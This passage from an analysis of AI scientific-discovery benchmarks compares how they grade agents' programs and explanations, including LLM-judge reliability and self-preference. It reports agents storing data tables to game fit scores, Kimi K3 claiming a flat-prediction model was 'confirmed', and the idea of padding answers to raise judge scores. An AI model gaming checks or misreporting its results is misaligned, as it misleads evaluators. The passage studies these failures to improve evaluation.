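DiscoverPhysics allows a more direct comparison because it scores a function and a written explanation from the same session. The table shows five of the eleven models. The prediction error is a geometric mean over the worlds, and the explanation score ranges from 0 to 1.

| Model | Prediction error | Explanation score | Worlds passed in one attempt |
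|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.002 | 0.59 | 21.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.01 | 0.61 | 26.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.1 | 0.33 | 4.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.7 | 0.14 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.7 | 0.29 | 0.9% |

GPT-5.5 made the best predictions, while Claude Opus 4.7 gave the best explanations. Wiemann and colleagues take this as a sign that GPT-5.5 can fit the data well without necessarily understanding it.

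The two leading models are poor evidence for that conclusion. Their explanation scores differ by only 0.02, and each score has a standard error of 0.03. Given five attempts per world, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 11 of the 22 worlds and GPT-5.5 passed 8, a larger gap but still only three worlds.

GPT-5.5's lead in prediction is also hard to interpret because the score is a geometric mean of errors. Cutting an error from 0.0001 to 0.000001 lowers this mean exactly as much as cutting one from 10 to 0.1, even though it only refines a nearly perfect prediction, perhaps through better coefficients, while the cut from 10 to 0.1 turns a complete failure into a near pass. A model could therefore get a very low average error by making extremely precise predictions in the worlds it has already worked out.

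Qwen3.5-397B is a clearer case. Its average prediction error is right at the pass mark, so a fair share of its functions probably met the prediction requirement. But its average explanation score is only 0.33, and it passed 4.5% of worlds on a single attempt. It would have scored much higher on a benchmark that graded only predictions.

In the bottom two rows, GPT-5.4 explained the worlds about twice as well as gpt-oss-20b, but its average prediction error was almost ten times as large. Gpt-oss-20b's error of 0.7 is only slightly better than the error from always predicting the average position, and GPT-5.4's error of 6.7 is far worse. This may be because a law that predicts large movements can put particles far off course if it contains a mistake, whereas a function that predicts very little movement can't be off by much. When errors are this large, comparing them is a poor way to tell which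 agent understood more.

### Do harder tests narrow the gap?

Defenders of prediction tests can reply that a wrong law passes only when the tests are too easy. If an evaluator tests enough unfamiliar conditions, a program that merely fits the data should eventually fail. Murphy cites a supporting theoretical result by Richens and Everitt (2024), which links reliable prediction across a rich set of interventions to having a causal model of the system. But he adds that passing a finite set of tests does not prove that an agent has found the true causes.

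A network world in Unsatz shows how a harder test can separate two similar laws. DeepSeek v4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra both found all sixteen links between the world's twelve nodes but described the links differently. In DeepSeek's program, the pull of one node on another is proportional to the difference d between their values. In GPT-6 Astra's, it is proportional to tanh(d), which levels off as d grows.

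| Difference d | Proportional pull | Pull that levels off |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| 2.4 | 2.40 | 0.98 |

In ordinary experiments, all the nodes start between −0.2 and 0.2, so two nodes never start more than 0.4 apart, and the two laws give nearly the same pull. In the out-of-range tests, the difference can reach 2.4, where one law gives more than twice the pull of the other. DeepSeek's program had an error of 0.97, while GPT-6 Astra's passed with 0.094. The programs also differed in how each node behaves on its own, so their different treatment of the links may not explain the whole gap in error.

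The wider results also suggest that the tests reject many programs that would look successful if judged only by their fit to the agent's own data. Ji and colleagues examined 321 failed programs that made usable predictions in non-random worlds. About half of them, 163, fitted that data with a root training error below 0.1.

Flexible curve fitting did even worse. Ji and colleagues trained neural networks on data from 44 worlds, and none passed in any of them, whereas GPT-6 Astra solved 20. Every network failed the out-of-range tests in the 32 worlds where the system changes over time. The networks may have lacked data or training, so their failure doesn't prove that such a method could never pass, but it does show that fitting a flexible curve wasn't an easy way to pass.

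Programs that pass are also more likely to have the right links between variables. This could be because easy worlds have simple links that agents find more often, so Ji and colleagues compared programs within the same world. In 47 worlds, some agents passed and others failed. On average, the passing programs matched the true links better than the failing ones in 31 of these worlds, equally well in 11 and worse in 5. This is good evidence that programs closer to the truth are more likely to pass, even though almost all the passing programs still differ from the true one in their terms.

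The theory that Murphy cites is about interventions, but only 22 of the 321 failed programs in Unsatz had their worst errors on interventions. The worst errors were on out-of-range tests for 154 programs and on long runs for 145. Interventions may be milder tests, since many of them stay closer to the conditions that agents can explore.

Passing these tests doesn't require what most people would call understanding, either, because an automatic search over formulas can pass them without taking into account what the variables mean. In the 16 worlds where nothing changes over time, older equation-finding programs together solved 10, compared with 9 each for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The comparison isn't even, because the older programs had several methods and up to three datasets per world.

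Making the tests harder has a drawback, because a useful law can fail outside the range where it holds. Newton's formula for kinetic energy, ½mv², is less than 1% too low at a tenth of the speed of light, but 28% too low at six-tenths. A physicist who could only experiment at the lower speeds would have little reason to doubt the formula, yet it would fail a test at the higher one. Unsatz's solvability check reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because the data an agent can collect may still favor a simpler law.

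Evaluators can only make tests this demanding if they can run new experiments. A simulator lets them do this under almost any condition, but SciLaws-Real uses existing data, so its tests can't go beyond what somebody has measured. The validity rubrics partly make up for this. For example, a requirement that a formula never become negative works like a prediction test between or beyond the data points, with scientific knowledge in place of a measurement. Evaluators can use it to detect impossible values, but not to choose between two formulas that both give plausible values where nobody has any data.

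## How can an explanation in words be graded?

An evaluator can run a program on new experiments but can't run an explanation in words. Comparing the explanation's wording with a reference answer doesn't work either. "The force weakens exponentially, not as a power of distance" and "the force weakens as a power of distance, not exponentially" contain the same words but have opposite meanings. "Each extra unit of distance cuts the pull by the same fraction" agrees with the first sentence but shares few words with it.

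Benchmarks therefore need a judge to compare meanings. Their designers have to decide what the judge should count, and in particular whether an agent should lose marks for a true statement that the reference answer doesn't contain.

### A rubric for each world

In DiscoverPhysics, the judge compares each explanation with a rubric that a person wrote for that world. Wiemann and colleagues reproduce the rubric for their Yukawa world, in which a fixed particle attracts a moving one. In ordinary two-dimensional gravity, the field φ obeys ∇²φ = source, and the force weakens as 1/r. The Yukawa world has an extra term:

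∇²φ − φ/λ² = source

This term makes the field fade exponentially at distances beyond about λ, which is 2 in this world. Physicists call this effect screening. The agent can describe it in words without writing the equation.

| Score | What the explanation contains |
|---|---|
| 10 | Exponential screening, a length λ between about 1 and 4, and the correct roles of p₁ (source strength) and p₂ (inertia) |
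| 7–9 | Screening, but with λ badly wrong or not estimated, or with the roles of p₁ and p₂ confused |
| 4–6 | A steady attraction described as an ordinary power law, or screening with nothing about its scale |
| 1–3 | The wrong kind of law, such as one with waves, or no suppression with distance |
| 0 | Nothing relevant |

The rubric gives most of the credit for the idea of screening and little for precision, since an estimate of λ can be off by a factor of two and still earn ten points. But some of the rows overlap, so an explanation that describes screening without giving a length could fit either the 7–9 row or the 4–6 row. The pass mark is nine, so an explanation in the 7–9 row can pass or fail, and the rubric has no rule for choosing between an eight and a nine. Wiemann and colleagues concede that their pass marks are somewhat arbitrary, and they report average scores as well.

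In one of their sample verdicts, the overlap leads to a scoring error. DeepSeek-R1 described a steady attraction that weakens as 1/r^1.5 and correctly identified the roles of p₁ and p₂. This fits the 4–6 row almost exactly, but the judge gave it a 3, partly on the grounds that a power law was the wrong kind of law. The explanation would have failed anyway, but errors of this size affect the average scores.

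A judge can also follow a rubric faithfully and reach the wrong verdict. In a world called fractional, Qwen3.5-397B reported an inverse-square force, and its function had an average error of only 0.0005. The judge gave the explanation 5 out of 10 because it didn't mention a fractional operator or a force that decays more slowly than usual. But around a single source, a fractional operator produces an ordinary power-law force, so no experiment in this world can tell the two descriptions apart. The inverse-square force also decays faster than usual, contrary to the rubric. A better judge using the same rubric would probably have made the same mistake.

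### Does a true extra finding cost marks?

Panigrahi, Videnović and Brbić (2026), in *HEUREKABENCH*, ask agents open-ended questions about data from single-cell biology, such as how the expression of cytokines, a group of signalling proteins, changes in ageing muscle. To write the reference answers, they had language models extract findings from 22 papers in *Nature* and *Cell* and match them with the papers' code. Reviewers then ran the code and kept 41 findings they could reproduce, which became the basis for 50 open-ended questions.

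The judge, GPT-4o, splits the agent's answer and the reference into atomic facts, which are single statements about a condition, a trend or a conclusion. It then scores the answer from 1 to 5 based on how many of the reference facts the answer contains in full or in part. An answer gets a 5 only if it contains all of them and contradicts none. Extra findings don't lower the score unless they conflict with the reference, because an agent exploring a large dataset may find something true that the paper left out.

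Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *FIRE-Bench*, use a stricter rule. Each of their 30 main tasks comes from a published study of how language models behave. The agent receives the research question and has to design and run its own experiments. GPT-5.2 then breaks the agent's conclusion and the published finding into separate claims and checks which ones match. The score combines two proportions:

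precision P = share of the agent's claims that the reference supports

recall R = share of the reference's claims that the agent found

F₁ = 2PR / (P + R)

One task asks how a model's accuracy depends on where the relevant document appears in a long input. In the published study, accuracy is highest when the document is at the start or end and lowest when it is in the middle. Suppose the reference contains exactly three claims, one for each position, and an agent reports all three. The agent also reports that accuracy falls as the number of documents grows, which its experiments clearly establish but the reference doesn't mention.

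Under the HeurekaBench rule, the answer gets a 5 because it contains every reference fact and contradicts none. Under the FIRE-Bench rule, three of the agent's four claims match, so precision is 0.75. Recall is 1, so F₁ is 2 × 0.75 × 1 / 1.75, or 0.86, which is 0.14 lower than it would have been without the extra finding, even though that finding is true.

| Answer | HeurekaBench score | FIRE-Bench F₁ |
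|---|---|---|
| All three reference claims | 5 | 1.00 |
| All three, plus one true extra | 5 | 0.86 |
| All three, plus three true extras | 5 | 0.67 |
| Two of the three, nothing else | Below 5 | 0.80 |

The two rules rank the last two answers in opposite order. Under FIRE-Bench's rule, an agent that missed part of the finding scores higher than one that found all of it and three other true things.

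HeurekaBench's leniency also has a drawback. The judge doesn't check whether an extra finding is true, so a false one isn't penalized if the reference doesn't cover the subject. An agent could list every trend it can think of to make it more likely that the list includes the right ones.

Wang and colleagues checked how often their rule penalizes reasonable findings. They sorted the unmatched claims into four groups and found that only 4.5% to 10.9%, depending on the agent, were plausible alternative conclusions. Between 76% and 95% either contradicted the published finding or didn't address the question. This suggests that the rule rarely penalizes a good answer to the question. Claims that didn't address the question made up 48% of the unmatched ones for the weakest agent and 11% for the strongest. Some of these may still be true, but the analysis doesn't show how many.

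The HeurekaBench rule suits exploratory work, where the reference answer covers only part of what the data contain and a scientist will check any new leads. The FIRE-Bench rule is better for narrow questions with nearly complete references, and for uses where false claims do harm.

A strict grading rule works well in a simulated world because the designer knows the whole law. If an agent describes a drag force that isn't in the simulator, the claim is false. A true consequence of the law, such as how long an orbit takes, may be missing from the rubric, but the evaluator can check it by running the simulation.

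### Weighted criteria from a hidden paper

Counting claims treats them all as equally important, which suits a long research report poorly. *ResearchClawBench* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, gives each grading criterion a weight. Its 40 tasks come from published papers in ten fields. The agent receives raw data, related literature and a task description, but not the paper, and writes a full report. Experts turn the hidden paper's main results into a list of criteria for the judge, GPT-5.1.

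In one astronomy task, agents use measurements of two black holes to constrain the properties of a hypothetical low-mass particle. Reading in the measurements and summarizing them correctly is worth 20% of the score, and working out which particle masses they exclude is worth 30%. Other criteria cover results such as limits on how strongly the particles interact with each other.

A score of 50 means the work matches the paper, and higher scores are for work that goes beyond it. An agent that matched the paper on the first two criteria and scored zero on the rest would get 0.2 × 50 + 0.3 × 50, or 25. The best agent, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 21.5.

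Graders can use the criteria to credit partial success and identify what is missing. In a physics task about checking a quantum computer's output, the agent OpenClaw correctly found that fidelity falls as the circuit gets deeper. It scored 47 and 40 on two criteria, close to the 50 that marks a match. Its total was only 27.45 because it left out several independent checks and a model of the errors from individual gates.

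But an agent may not need the same checks as the paper to reach a sound conclusion. The most common problems in the benchmark's error analysis include differences from the paper's data processing, baselines and validation. Some of these are surely mistakes, but others could be valid alternatives. Claim matching, as in FIRE-Bench, is more flexible because the agent can reach the published conclusion by any route.

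*ResearchClawBench* also scores presentation separately from content. The judge gave seven agents between 72 and 76 points for professionalism, but their averages on the main criteria ranged from 13 to 21.5. Professionalism and three other general qualities, such as depth, correlated only weakly with the main score. A benchmark that asked a judge for one overall impression could easily reward polished writing.

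### Is a correct statement a discovery or a guess?

None of these scores show where a correct statement came from. In the simplest DiscoverPhysics world, Claude Opus 4.7 explained that the force is p₁/(2πr) and called 1/(2π) the universal constant of two-dimensional gravity. The judge gave it ten points and praised the constant as an accurate extra detail. But 1/(2π) is about 0.159, and when the evaluator fitted the constant to part of the agent's data, the result was 0.191. The agent may have found a better value in its other measurements, but it more likely took the constant from its knowledge of the theory. The rubric has no criterion for distinguishing a measured constant from a recalled one.

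Panigrahi and colleagues try to prevent this by removing questions that language models can answer without the data. Wang and colleagues compared tasks from papers published before and after each model's training cutoff. At the same level of difficulty, agents did no better overall on the older papers, which they could have seen in training. This is weak evidence, though, because some groups contained only one or two tasks.

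Yang and colleagues address the problem more directly in LongChang, the simulated room where agents explore without a research task. In its final report, the agent must cite the turns that support each conclusion. A judge, GPT-6.1-Sol, then compares the report with the hidden law and the full session record, including the notes the agent wrote before each action.

The judge decides separately whether a report is correct and whether it is supported, and a report must be both to count as a discovery. It is correct if it identifies the altered law, including which objects the law affects and what triggers it. It is supported if the recorded experiments justify every claim at the level of certainty the agent expressed.

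In one scene, red balls attract each other with a force that weakens as the square of the distance. An agent that saw two red balls drift together once and announced an inverse-square law would be correct but would have no support for the exponent. One real report was supported but not correct. It established that the tested red balls attracted each other, but not how the force varied with distance or whether it applied to other red balls.

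Over 42 runs each in the altered scenes, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 identified the altered laws about equally often but differed completely on support.

| Model | Correct | Supported | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.0% | 97.6% | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 16.7% | 0% | 0% |

If Yang and colleagues had scored only correctness, the two models would have been one run apart, with 8 correct reports against 7.

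Claude Opus 5 could have scored zero without guessing everything, because a single unsupported claim fails the whole report. Longer reports are therefore more likely to fail. If each claim had a 95% chance of being supported, a report with 20 independent claims would pass only 36% of the time. Claude Opus 5 averaged 86 turns per run, compared with 39 for GPT-6 Astra, so it probably had more to report and more chances to make a mistake.

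The results for the other models fit this explanation. Seven of the twelve models had no supported reports, and each of the seven built working apparatus in at least 33 of its 45 runs (three of the 45 were in an ordinary scene). The other five models each built working apparatus in at most 16 runs. Agents have to report every construction and every failed action, so a complicated investigation gives the judge more to find fault with. Scoring each claim separately would show whether Claude Opus 5 made one careless claim per report or had little evidence for any of them.

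The ordinary scene, where no law differs from real physics, shows why the support check is useful. The judge rejected 36% of the reports on this scene, either for false claims of altered laws or for unsupported explanations. DeepSeek Flash, for example, noticed that a ball travelled farther on a grey tile and concluded that the tile had less friction. The model had pushed the ball equally hard each time, but the ball was already moving before each push, so different starting speeds could explain the result.

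In SciGame, Zhao and colleagues combine correctness and evidence in a single explanation score. The judge gives 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of three criteria, and the explanation score is the average. The criteria are whether the explanation correctly describes how the inputs affect the output, whether it gives a valid comparison or scaling rule, and whether it stays within what the evidence and assumptions support.

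An agent can do well on these criteria without knowing the law. On altered laws from recent papers, GPT-5.6 Terra had an explanation score of 0.64 when it received four preset observations and 0.82 when it chose its own experiments, but its prediction score fell from 0.43 to 0.06. In a single run, a prediction score of 0.06 would mean that the average error was about 16 times the tolerance. The agent may have learned from its experiments which inputs raise or lower the output, and described this accurately and cautiously, without finding a usable formula. The explanation score is still informative, but it measures something much weaker than knowledge of the law.

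### How do evaluators check a judge?

The usual way to check a judge is to have experts grade some of the same answers without seeing the judge's scores or which model wrote each answer. The percentage of answers on which the judge and experts agree is easy to understand but can be misleading. Suppose the judge and the experts each mark 90% of answers as wrong. Even if they chose those answers independently and at random, they would agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²).

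Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In this example, an observed agreement of 89% gives κ = 0.07/0.18, or about 0.39. If both had marked half the answers as wrong, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 89% would give κ = 0.78. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Experts also disagree with each other, so a judge can't be expected to reach 1. Huang and colleagues compared their three SciLaws judges with five researchers, and the researchers with one another. For each judge, they drew 135 answers, 15 from each of nine models. They spread the sample across the judge's scores so that common, easy cases wouldn't dominate.

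| What the judge decides | Exact agreement with experts | κ, judge and experts | κ between experts (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a model recalled a published formula | 89% | 0.77 | 0.76 (0.62–0.88) |
| Whether a formula meets scientific requirements | 92% | 0.82 | 0.87 (0.82–0.91) |
| How much of the hidden structure a formula recovers | 66.7% | 0.84 | 0.84 (0.74–0.90) |

The last row can have both the lowest exact agreement and the highest κ because this κ takes into account the size of each disagreement. The structure score has five levels, and Huang and colleagues used a version of κ that penalizes a two-level disagreement four times as much as a one-level disagreement. The judge was within one level of the experts on 98.5% of the answers. Errors this small have little effect on a model's average, but they matter more for the share of laws that a model fully recovers, because a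 law counts as fully recovered at a score of 1 but not at 0.75.

The comparison slightly favours the judges. Huang and colleagues compared each judge with the combined verdict of the five experts, which is less erratic than any one expert's, but compared the experts with each other in pairs. Comparing the judges with individual experts is fairer, and gives κ values from 0.66 to 0.88, which is still similar to the agreement between experts.

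These three judges graded formulas and code, but prose leaves more room for interpretation. HeurekaBench provides the best evidence on grading prose. Eleven biologists scored 25 answers from one agent, and GPT-4o's score was within one point of their most common score on 23 of them. Agreement within one point is a lenient standard on a five-point scale when most answers score low, and in one run 30 of this agent's 50 answers got 2 or less. The rank correlation of 0.93 is more convincing because it shows that GPT-4o and the biologists ranked the answers in nearly the same order.

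For FIRE-Bench, Wang and colleagues checked a third of the reference cases by hand. The automatic grading had a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.86, which suggests it misses valid matches more often than it accepts false ones. If so, agents' true scores are slightly higher than the published ones.

A judge can agree closely with experts and still grade wrongly, because experts who work from the same faulty rubric or reference answer can repeat its errors. An expert using the fractional-world rubric might well have done so.

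### Do judges favour their own model family?

A judge model might give higher scores to explanations written in a style like its own, or accept errors that it and a closely related model both make. This is a concern for DiscoverPhysics, where Claude Opus 4.6 is the only judge and Claude Opus 4.7 has the highest explanation score.

Wiemann and colleagues offer some evidence that their judge did not favour models from its own family. The judge scored GPT-5.5's explanations higher than Claude Opus 4.7's when agents could run only 2, 4 or 8 rounds of experiments, and scored Claude Opus 4.7's higher only with 16 rounds. They argue that a biased judge would be unlikely to produce this pattern.

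This is good evidence against a large bias, but there could still be a small one, because GPT-5.5 may have been far enough ahead in the shorter sessions to win despite it. Claude Opus 4.7 leads by only 0.02 in the main results, so a bias of 0.03 would be enough to reverse the order. Wiemann and colleagues also mention that GPT-5.5 ranks higher on prediction error, but a program calculates that error, so it isn't evidence about whether the judge is biased. They acknowledge that their evidence doesn't settle the matter and that averaging several judges would be better.

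Panigrahi and colleagues compared three judges, GPT-4o, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three ranked the same three models in the same order, with Claude 4 Sonnet ahead of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and a Qwen model. GPT-4o therefore ranked a competitor's model above one from its own developer. But the models' average scores were fairly far apart (2.58, 2.08 and 1.85), so a modest bias might not have changed the order. GPT-4o agreed less closely with the other two judges on individual answers (κ = 0.81 and 0.71).

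The question is more pressing for LongChang, where an OpenAI model judges the reports and no people checked its verdicts. The two OpenAI models it graded, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Luna, had the highest support rates of the twelve models, at 97.6% and 38.1%. Bias is one possible reason. Another is that both models had less to misreport, because they ran fairly short investigations and seldom or never built apparatus. In SciGame, GPT-6 Astra is both the judge and one of the models tested, which Zhao and colleagues list as a limitation.

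Evaluators could test for this bias without running new experiments. They could remove the model's name from the saved explanations, then have judges from other model families grade them and human experts grade a sample.

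## What goes wrong when the answer is a program?

An agent that writes a program has to give exact numbers. "The population grows more slowly when food is scarce" fits many laws, but a program has to specify how much more slowly, and at what level of food. The evaluator can then run the program under any conditions, including ones the agent never considered.

An evaluator can also run programs that the agent wrote and then abandoned, which would be impossible with only written summaries. Huang and colleagues did this for 66 of the SciLaws-Real problems by re-running the fitting code from saved sessions and scoring the candidate formulas on the held-out data. On average, GPT-5.4-mini's best candidate scored 0.14 higher than the formula it submitted, on a scale where 0.5 means matching the best published formula. For GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, the gap was only 0.03 to 0.04. Part of any such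 gap is luck, because picking the highest of many scores on one data set favors formulas that happen to fit that data well.

A program that runs and predicts well is not necessarily a law, though.

### Stored data in the form of a function

Suppose the hidden law is y = x^1.5, and an agent has measured y at each whole number x from 1 to 10. The agent submits a function that stores the ten measurements and returns the one whose x is nearest to the input. The function takes an x and returns a y, as any other law would, and it reproduces the agent's data perfectly. But at x = 4.4, it returns 8.0, where the true value is 9.2. At x = 20, it returns 31.6, the value stored for x = 10, where the true value is 89.4.

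A slightly better version draws straight lines between the stored points and is never more than 5% off between 1 and 10. But x = 20 is past the last stored point, and if the program falls back on the last stored value, it also returns 31.6.

Tests outside the measured range catch both functions, but some SciLaws-Real problems have no such tests because their held-out data lie among the training data. The prompt gives the range of each input in the held-out data, so an agent can know in advance that it won't have to extrapolate. On these problems, a stored table could earn a good fit score.

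Huang and colleagues therefore add an extra check to every problem. The judge that grades scientific validity also reads the code and looks for ways of storing data outside the declared formula. These include long lists of numbers, tables indexed by the input, averages copied from the data and too many constants. Ordinary fitted constants are allowed. A program that fails this check gets a validity score of zero, even if it meets every other requirement.

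| Share of problems where the program failed the check | Models |
|---|---|
| 0% | DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash |
| 0.8% | GPT-6, Claude Opus 4.8, DeepSeek-V4 Pro |
| 1.7% | GPT-5.5, GPT-4o-mini |
| 2.5% | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| 3.4% | GPT-5-mini, Qwen3.7-Max |
| 4.2% | GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.6 Sol |
| 5.1% | GLM-5.2 |
| 6.8% | Kimi K3 |
| 9.3% | Gemini 3.5 Flash |

Each model attempted 118 problems, so these rates amount to 53 failures in 1,652 attempts, or about 3%. The rates don't follow the models' general ability. GPT-4o-mini, which had the lowest average scores for fit, validity and structure, failed less often than Claude Opus 5.5.

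Even a low failure rate can affect a comparison between models, because a program that fails the check scores zero on validity for that problem. Gemini 3.5 Flash has an average validity of 74.6%, compared with 82.9% for GPT-6. If the eleven Gemini programs that failed the check had scored as well as its others, its average would be 82.3%. The same adjustment would raise GPT-6's average to 83.6%. Most of the gap between the two models could therefore come from this check.

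The check does not affect the fit score, so a stored table that predicts well still raises a model's average fit. A reader who looks only at the average fit will miss the problem.

Failing the check doesn't prove that an agent tried to cheat, either, because the judge sees only the code. A program with forty constants can fail whether the agent included them because the problem seemed to need them or used them to copy the data. The judge's instructions mention caps for each problem but also use words such as "large" and "excessive", which leave room for interpretation. The judge's high overall agreement with human experts doesn't show how accurate it is on this requirement.

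### How much freedom should a program have?

Unsatz limits hidden capacity in advance, by having agents write in a small modeling language instead of Python. A program in this language might look like this:

```
class ODE
state n, f
latent f
input u
param g, m, c
d n/dt = g*n*f - m*n
d f/dt = u - c*n*f
obs y1 = n
```

Here a population n grows by eating a hidden food supply f and dies at rate m. The experimenter adds food at rate u, and the last line connects the measured channel y1 to the population. The shared fitter has to find g, m, c and the starting amount of food.

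The language has arithmetic and a fixed set of functions, such as powers, exponentials, saturation curves and threshold switches. Some types of world add functions such as time delays or spatial derivatives. A program can have at most 16 fitted coefficients, including the starting values of hidden states. Its equations can contain at most 400 variables, numbers and operations in total, or 1,200 in the largest networks.

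Ji and colleagues measured what these limits exclude by trying to write 368 named scientific models in the language. Six did not fit. Two of them have too many coefficients, with 26 in the Hodgkin–Huxley equations for nerve signals and 17 in a model of the body clock. The other four contain spatial derivatives of a higher order than the language allows. The limits rarely blocked the agents' programs. Of the nearly 36,000 programs that agents sent to the fitter or submitted, the benchmark rejected 104 for having too many coefficients and 62 for being too long. The true programs have between 4 and 15 coefficients.

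But 16 coefficients are enough to overfit. A polynomial of degree nine has only ten, and it can pass exactly through all ten points in the x^1.5 example. It is correct to two decimal places at x = 4.4 but gives about −177 at x = 20. The limit also counts only the coefficients that the fitter estimates, not numbers that the agent types in directly. An agent could build the ten-entry table from threshold switches with about 40 elements, a tenth of the allowance. The out-of-range tests would reject both programs.

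Of the 99 final programs that used all 16 allowed coefficients, 13% passed, compared with 37% of those that used fewer. The extra coefficients didn't necessarily cause the failures, since agents may have added them because those worlds were harder.

DiscoverPhysics uses ordinary Python but lets the agent leave only five coefficients for the evaluator to fit. This prevents an agent from submitting a very flexible function and relying on the evaluator to fit it to the data. As in Unsatz, the limit doesn't cover numbers typed into the code. It can also make honest answers harder to write. In the world with ten invisible particles, their starting positions on a plane alone take twenty numbers, so an agent modeling each particle would have to work out most of them without the evaluator's help. A limit of five would also be too tight for Unsatz, where at least half of the true programs have seven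 or more coefficients.

| Remedy | What it restricts | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Small language with at most 16 fitted coefficients (Unsatz) | The functions and size of the program | A few known laws, and the convenience of a familiar language |
| Python with at most five fitted coefficients (DiscoverPhysics) | How much the evaluator fits for the agent | Easy fitting of laws with many unknowns |
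| Free Python with a judge that reads the code (SciLaws-Real) | Stored data and excess constants | A fixed rule that gives the same verdict every time |

For simulated worlds, the small language seems the best of these options because the evaluator can test answers far outside the agent's data and catch most of what the limits let through. SciLaws-Real has no simulator to produce new data, so it depends more on inspection. Its designers could make that inspection more predictable by having a program count the constants and leaving only the unclear cases to the judge.

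### Failures unrelated to the science

A program that doesn't run gets no credit, even if the idea behind it is correct. In SciLaws-Real, a failed import, a crash or an output of the wrong shape earns a fit score of zero, the same as no submission. Across both halves of the benchmark, the share of runs that ended with a working formula ranged from 90.3% for DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash to 99.2% for DeepSeek-V4 Pro.

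That difference is large enough to affect the ranking. V4 Pro has an average fit score of 44.0% and V4.1 Flash has 40.6%. Dividing each score by the share of working submissions gives 44.3% and 45.0%, which reverses the order. The calculation is rough because it assumes that failures were equally common in both halves and that the affected problems were of average difficulty. Still, the published gap may reflect how reliably the models produce working code more than how well they find formulas.

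Huang and colleagues try to reduce such losses. On the last turn, the agent can only submit a formula, and it gets one retry if the system can't read the submission. They also give reasoning models a high output limit, because a lower one cut the code off mid-expression.

In Unsatz, Ji and colleagues classified the outcomes of 396 investigations, covering nine agents and 44 worlds.

| Outcome | Investigations |
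|---|---|
| Passed | 91 |
| Program ran but predicted badly | 265 |
| Simulation broke down or gave invalid output on a hidden test | 15 |
| Program left out a required channel | 16 |
| No submission | 9 |

The last two rows are what they call unscientific errors, mistakes unrelated to the system under study. These account for 25 of the 305 failures, or 8%. The breakdowns in the middle row are harder to classify, because a badly chosen equation can also make a simulation's values grow without limit.

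Across all 80 worlds, the top two agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, together solved 86 of 160 investigations and made one unscientific error. The two lowest-ranked agents, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Kimi K3, solved 34 and made nine such errors. Even if the bottom pair had solved a world in place of each of its eight extra errors, it would still have solved 44 fewer than the top pair.

This comparison leaves out the agents with the most missing submissions, which were in the middle of the ranking. GLM 5.3 submitted nothing in 11 of its 80 investigations, and Qwen 3.8 Max in 7. GLM 5.3 ran out of room in its context or output in 20 investigations, and Qwen 3.8 Max in 40. GLM 5.3 solved 22 of the 69 worlds for which it submitted a program. At that rate, the missing 11 would have added three or four, enough to move it from sixth place to third but still far below Claude Fable 5.1's 38. The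 main conclusion therefore holds, but small differences in the middle of the table may have little to do with how well the agents do science.

### The spectroscopy case

One Unsatz world shows how hard it can be to separate a coding mistake from a scientific one. The agent measures the intensity of a signal while it varies the frequency, field, temperature and resolution. Its program can use each of these settings only if it includes a line connecting that setting to a variable. The language description contains this rule, but Claude Fable 5.1, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek v4.1 Flash all left the lines out at first. Their programs ran, but did not use the settings and so predicted the same intensity whatever their values.

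Claude tested the connection on a very small program, found the mistake and added the missing lines. The training error fell from 0.835 to 0.014 on the same 79 measurements. The final program passed easily, with a hidden-test error of 0.016.

Kimi and DeepSeek both attributed the problem to the fitting. Kimi set the coefficients by hand and submitted a program that predicted 0.034 for every measurement, although the real values ranged from 0.031 to 0.197. It then reported that the model was confirmed. DeepSeek replaced the formula with one it had derived by hand, which predicted zero everywhere. Both had collected more measurements than Claude. Their training errors were more than 500 times those of the two agents that succeeded, a clear sign that something was wrong.

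Although the original mistake wasn't a scientific one, responding to it took a basic experimental skill, which is checking whether an instrument is connected before blaming it. Claude did this and the other two didn't. The score is still a poor guide to what Kimi and DeepSeek had learned about the signal. To find out, the evaluator could add the four missing lines to their programs, refit the coefficients and run the hidden tests.

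A warning during the session might have prevented the problem. Unsatz can't always give one, because some worlds contain decoy channels, and an agent that was warned whenever it left out a required channel could work out which channels were decoys. But this world had no decoys, and a message that the settings weren't connected would have given nothing away.

### Do the code and the words describe the same law?

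When an agent submits both a program and an explanation, a reader will naturally assume that they match. DeepSeek's work in the spectroscopy world is a counterexample. Its prose described a Gaussian factor, the bell-shaped curve e^(−z²). In the program, it wrote this as

exp(-pow(z,2))

which is a Gaussian in most programming languages. In Unsatz's language, however, pow keeps the sign of its input, so pow(−2, 2) is −4 instead of 4. At z = −2, the program gives e⁴, or about 54.6, where a Gaussian gives e⁻⁴, or about 0.018. On one side of the peak, the curve shoots up instead of fading away. GPT-6 Astra and Claude avoided this by multiplying z by itself. Unsatz grades only the program, so the mismatch couldn't earn DeepSeek any credit, but somebody who read only its explanation would have had the wrong idea of what it submitted.

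DiscoverPhysics grades both the function and the explanation, but in the procedure Wiemann and colleagues describe, the score doesn't depend on whether the two agree.

This gap is fairly small for submissions that pass a world. The function has to predict well and the explanation has to contain what the rubric requires, so the two can disagree only about something the rubric doesn't cover. For example, Claude Opus 4.7's explanation of the simplest world got full marks although its constant differed from the one the evaluator fitted in the function. The gap matters more for the average scores, which include submissions that failed one or both parts. A model could get a good average on each part with functions and explanations that describe different laws.

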